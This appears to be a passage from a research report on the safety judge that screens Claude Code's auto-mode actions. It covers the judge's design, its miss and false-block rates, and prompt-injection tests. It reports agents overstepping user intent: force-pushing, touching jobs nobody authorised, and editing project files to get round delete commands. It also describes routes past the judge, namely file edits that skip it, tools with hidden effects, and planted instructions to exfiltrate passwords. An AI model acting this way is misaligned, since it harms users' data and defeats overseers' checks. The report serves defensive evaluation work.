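The agent's prose could contain a persuasive excuse, for example that the user had already approved a deletion. Tool results include web pages and files, where outsiders can plant instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the judge doesn't read the page. It does receive the command that sends the passwords and can compare it with what the user asked for.

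Anthropic also tested showing the judge the agent's prose and the tool results. This made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own account. The judge missed the fewest when the user's messages were left out along with the agent's prose and the tool results, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

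Leaving out tool results also saves computation. In *SWE-BENIGN*, the median record was about 82,000 tokens long with tool results and about 16,000 in a reduced version.

The judge loses context as a result. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, or whose job it is. Anthropic has since restored some context. It now tells the judge whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there, and what work is at risk before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. An outsider has less influence over facts like these than over the text of a web page.

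Withholding tool results from the judge doesn't protect the agent, which still has to read them. If the agent follows an instruction planted in one, it might choose an action that looks legitimate to the judge. Anthropic therefore runs a separate probe on tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the probe detects a likely injection.

The judge also checks tasks that the agent hands to helper agents. A helper treats the main agent's instructions as its user's request, so a judge given only the helper's record would count everything in them as authorised by the user.

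### What each stage catches

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 generated attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
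| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check keeps about 5% (0.4/8.5) of the false flags. It keeps about 89% (83/93.4) of the correct flags on the real cases and about 96% on the synthetic cases. When dangerous actions are rare, a block is therefore about 19 times as likely to be correct as a flag from the first check alone.

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check prevents about 81 false blocks and adds about 0.1 misses per 1,000 actions. By the blocking rule, it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. On some systems a miss may well exceed that ratio, because a false block leads to one retry, while a miss could destroy a production database.

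However, the one-token check would be hard to use alone. With a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the agent would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to go back to clicking "approve". With a rate of 0.4%, this would take about 5,000 harmless actions. These figures assume that the 10,000 test actions resemble a normal session. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the test actions include some that skip the judge. If half of them skip it, the false-positive rate among judged actions is about twice as high.

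The 17% is much less certain than the false-positive rate. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% can't be a simple count, because 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 cases. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

The choice of cases could also make the rate too low. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so oversteps that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first check on these cases, which may lower the rate further.

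In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, and the judge treated the request as permission. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge took that approval to cover the new one.

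This probably explains much of the difference between the two checks. A quick check that errs towards blocking will stop a force-push because it looks dangerous, while a model that reasons about the same command can produce a justification for allowing it. Withholding text from the judge doesn't help here, since the misleading words are the user's own. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

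### The judge compared with human reviewers

A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who coded in an environment built for the study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

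The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands that only one of them blocked, and the other cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

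Requiring approval from both the judge and a tester would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%. A person who approves requests out of habit therefore adds almost no protection beyond the judge's. The testers also stopped fewer commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the judge's rate stayed the same.

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were working on a project that wasn't theirs, on a system where they had nothing to lose, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A programmer with access to a company's live database might read more closely. But ordinary users don't seem much more careful. By August they were approving 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, however, so people do review the agent's work when asked about something larger than a single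 command.

The choice of commands also favoured the judge, because they were clearly dangerous, whereas the judge typically misses cases that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% rests on much less evidence than 1,053 independent cases would provide. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for either side.

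The result is still good evidence that the judge does better than a person approving actions out of habit. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent comment on the announcement, accepts this but points out that 11% of the commands got past the judge. The experiment doesn't show that the judge does better than a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who actually check every action.

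Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where an agent can do more damage. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of work people did in each mode.

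### Tests with planted attacks

Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the judge more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the judge again, partly on attacks it had kept secret.

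Anthropic reports that the revised judge missed 7% of attacks across both sets, down from 12%. The secret set is the fairer test, since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the judge to it. On that set, the revised judge caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original judge also missed 12% of attacks on this set, the revised judge would miss 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the revised judge, so it may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions overall.

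Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each containing text planted to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data. It ran each scenario ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

The ten runs of a scenario aren't independent tests. If each scenario counts as one test, zero successes in 72 is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adjusted them to the newer models and to auto mode would probably do better.

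The test also reveals very little about the judge, because almost no attacks would have succeeded without it. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if this average covers the same three models.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, provides a more useful comparison because its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was easier to hijack. When the model had full access to the computer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% did. The reviewer may therefore have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although the two modes could differ in other ways, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

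Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the zero result. Later that month, an outside researcher reported an attack on auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs in each setup, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. He called these samples small.

### Tasks with unclear limits

The least favourable results come from a test without an attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in April 2026 in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the request were not. One task asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names. Fixed rules defined which jobs the user had authorised the agent to touch, and touching any other job counted as unsafe. A language model applied these rules to each action and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50.

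The agents took or attempted 253 actions that would change something. More than a third were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the judge.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the judge | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

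Overall, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. The file edits explain only part of this, since the judge also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. The agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without checks. With one run per task, that difference of about four tasks in 128 could easily be chance.

The edits mattered because the test environment stored its lists of jobs and data in project files. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, which had the same effect. On most programming projects, editing a file doesn't cancel a job, but some teams control servers and other live systems through project files, so the gap affects them. The routing that the *SWE-BENIGN* developers rebuilt in August still let edits inside the project through.

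Among the actions it judges, the judge misses some unsafe ones partly because it doesn't receive tool results. For example, the output of an earlier command may be the only evidence of whether a branch belongs to the user. Auto mode missed 94% of the unsafe actions in tasks that named a single target, compared with 78% in those with the widest targets. Ji and colleagues suggest that the judge responds to how much a command would affect rather than to whether the user authorised each item. They caution that the mix of tasks accounts for some of this difference.

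The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two rates cover different sets of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were oversteps that somebody had noticed in real work, so they were probably more conspicuous than average. Ji and colleagues built tasks in which the right and wrong targets were almost identical, and counted every wrong target as unsafe, even when little was at stake. They also counted file edits that no judge had checked.

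An operator's miss rate depends on how often its users give instructions like these. If a tenth of dangerous actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 23% of all dangerous actions. Anthropic gave the judge extra context during the summer, after the stress test. But knowing whether a repository is public wouldn't help the judge work out who owns a job, so these misses may have changed less than those in Apollo's test.

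### Commands that hide what they do

A later independent test examined a different limit of the design. Programmers often run a project's own tools with a short command such as "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and the judge receives the same command whether or not that file is harmful. Willison had raised a similar worry about malicious software packages.

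For *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The results therefore reflect the design of auto mode more than the performance of Anthropic's own judge.

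Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without any approval, though the run without approval used different surrounding software. Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's check with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and judge models. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On 682 more varied tasks from another benchmark, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

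Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. It records which files change, whether the command reads any passwords, and whether it tries to connect to a network. The judge receives the command and a short report of these records. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state.

In further tests outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues varied what the judge received. With the full conversation but no report, the judge allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With only the report and the command, it allowed harm in 1.0% and blocked none of the harmless versions. Adding the full conversation to the report raised these rates to 7.8% and 1.0%. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep some text from the judge, although every user request in this benchmark was harmless, so the user's intentions mattered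 less than they would in real use.

Caper's developers measured these figures themselves, partly on a benchmark they built, and no attacker tried to evade Caper. A malicious program could run harmlessly during the trial run and do damage later. A trial run also works only for effects that the system can undo, so Wu and colleagues disconnected the copy from the network. Caper checks only shell commands, so the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test would still go through.

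Isolation can limit the damage from misses of every kind, because an agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic listed isolation as an optional extra layer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
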